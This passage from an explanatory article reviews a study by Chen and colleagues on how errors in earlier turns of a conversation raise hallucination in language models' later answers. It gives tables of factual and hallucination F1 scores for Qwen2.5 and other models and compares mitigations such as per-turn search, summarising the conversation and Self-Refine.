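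- Hallucination F1, which combines the share of the model's statements that contradict the reference answer with the share of the reference's facts that the model's answer contradicts.

A statement that the reference answer neither supports nor contradicts lowers factual F1 but does not count as a hallucination. HalluHard defines hallucination much more broadly, so its hallucination scores are far higher and the two tests' scores are not comparable.

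Most of the 13 models had lower factual F1 and higher hallucination F1 after a conversation than without one. The newest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on both measures, with and without a conversation. Models built to reason step by step had no consistent advantage.

The loss was small for the two models in this table, though Chen and colleagues call it pronounced. "Tokens per correct fact" measures how wordy the answers were.

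| Model and setting | Factual F1 | Hallucination F1 | Tokens per correct fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), question alone | 19.86 | 3.52 | 367 |
| The same, after a conversation | 17.68 | 3.82 | 544 |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion parameters), question alone | 22.91 | 2.77 | 365 |
| The same, after a conversation | 22.05 | 3.12 | 434 |

The conversation lowered the smaller model's factual F1 by about two points and the larger model's by about one. Hallucination F1 rose by about 0.3 points for both. The clearest change for the smaller model was that it used almost 50% more text for each correct fact.

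The automatic scoring also makes mistakes, with an F1 of 83.6% on 1,687 human-labelled comparisons. These mistakes probably matter more for the exact scores than for comparing the same model on the same question, though longer answers could also affect the scoring.

### Correcting the earlier answers

The decline could come from the model's earlier mistakes or from the length of its input. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of length by giving the smaller Qwen model different amounts of the earlier conversation. More text made its answers wordier, but factual F1 fell only slightly and hallucination followed no clear pattern.

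For 100 finance questions, they then replaced the model's answers to all the lead-in questions with well-supported answers that people wrote using search engines and other tools. The final question stayed the same. The smaller Qwen model answered it more accurately, and with fewer hallucinations, than it did after its own earlier answers. It also did better than when it answered the final question alone.

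This is good evidence that the quality of earlier answers affects later ones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of errors, because the people's answers probably differed from the model's in other ways. They may have been shorter and better organized. They may also have included facts needed to answer the final question, which would explain why the model did better with them than with no conversation at all. A stricter experiment would correct only the false statements in the model's own answers.

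Chen and colleagues also planted errors. They chose 85 questions that GPT-4o had answered well on its own, with a factual F1 of at least 60% and no hallucinations. They then changed only the content of the turn before the final question, which contained one of the following:

- correct information on an unrelated subject
- false information on an unrelated subject
- false information on the subject of the question

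Factual F1 fell further with each of these, in that order. False information on the subject lowered it the most and also caused the largest rise in hallucination. Since the final question never changed, these results show directly that a model can carry a false statement from one turn into the next.

Part of the increase in hallucination would probably have happened even without the planted text. Chen and colleagues selected questions on which GPT-4o had made no errors, so its score could only stay the same or get worse. This does not affect the comparison between the three kinds of planted text. Planted errors may also be more blatant, or more central to the final question, than the ones a model makes by itself.

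The evidence from natural errors is weaker. When a model's earlier answers were more factual, its final answer tended to be too, but the correlation was only 0.36 for factuality and 0.25 for hallucination. The first accounts for about 13% of the variation, and the subject may explain some of that, since a model with little information about bond markets will probably answer every question about them badly.

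### Keeping old errors out of later replies

To address errors that could spread through the conversation, Chen and colleagues tried both looking up evidence at every turn and removing unreliable text before the system answers.

Chen and colleagues first gave the smaller Qwen model a search system. Its factual F1 was 40.77 when it answered the final question alone, and 41.01 when it answered after a conversation in which it had searched at every turn using only the current question. The difference is only 0.24 points, and hallucination F1 was still slightly higher after the conversation (2.01, compared with 1.87). It is therefore safer to conclude that search roughly cancelled the loss of correct facts than to say, as Chen and colleagues do, that it reversed the decline.

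Searching at every turn with the whole conversation as the query gave a lower factual F1 of 37.82. Gupta and colleagues found that adding two earlier turns helped on DialFact, but they were looking for the page needed to check a single claim, which often contained a pronoun.

Chen and colleagues tested the other approach on the larger Qwen model, without search. They compared four ways of handling the conversation before the final answer.

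| Method | Factual F1 | Hallucination F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 22.91 | 2.77 |
| After a conversation, no change | 22.05 | 3.12 |
| Instruction to rely mainly on its own knowledge | 21.89 | 3.05 |
| Summary of the conversation | 24.05 | 3.28 |
| Selection of the useful parts | 24.10 | 3.19 |
| Self-Refine (the model criticizes and rewrites its answer) | 19.84 | 2.90 |

Selecting or summarizing raised factual F1 above its level for the question alone, but hallucination F1 also rose slightly. Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to removing noise. If the noise that mattered was false information, hallucination should have fallen too. It may not have fallen because the model selected what to keep, and a model that generated a false statement may not identify it as false a turn later. Self-Refine reduced hallucination the most but lowered factual F1 by more than two points, and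 none of the four methods brought hallucination back down to 2.77.
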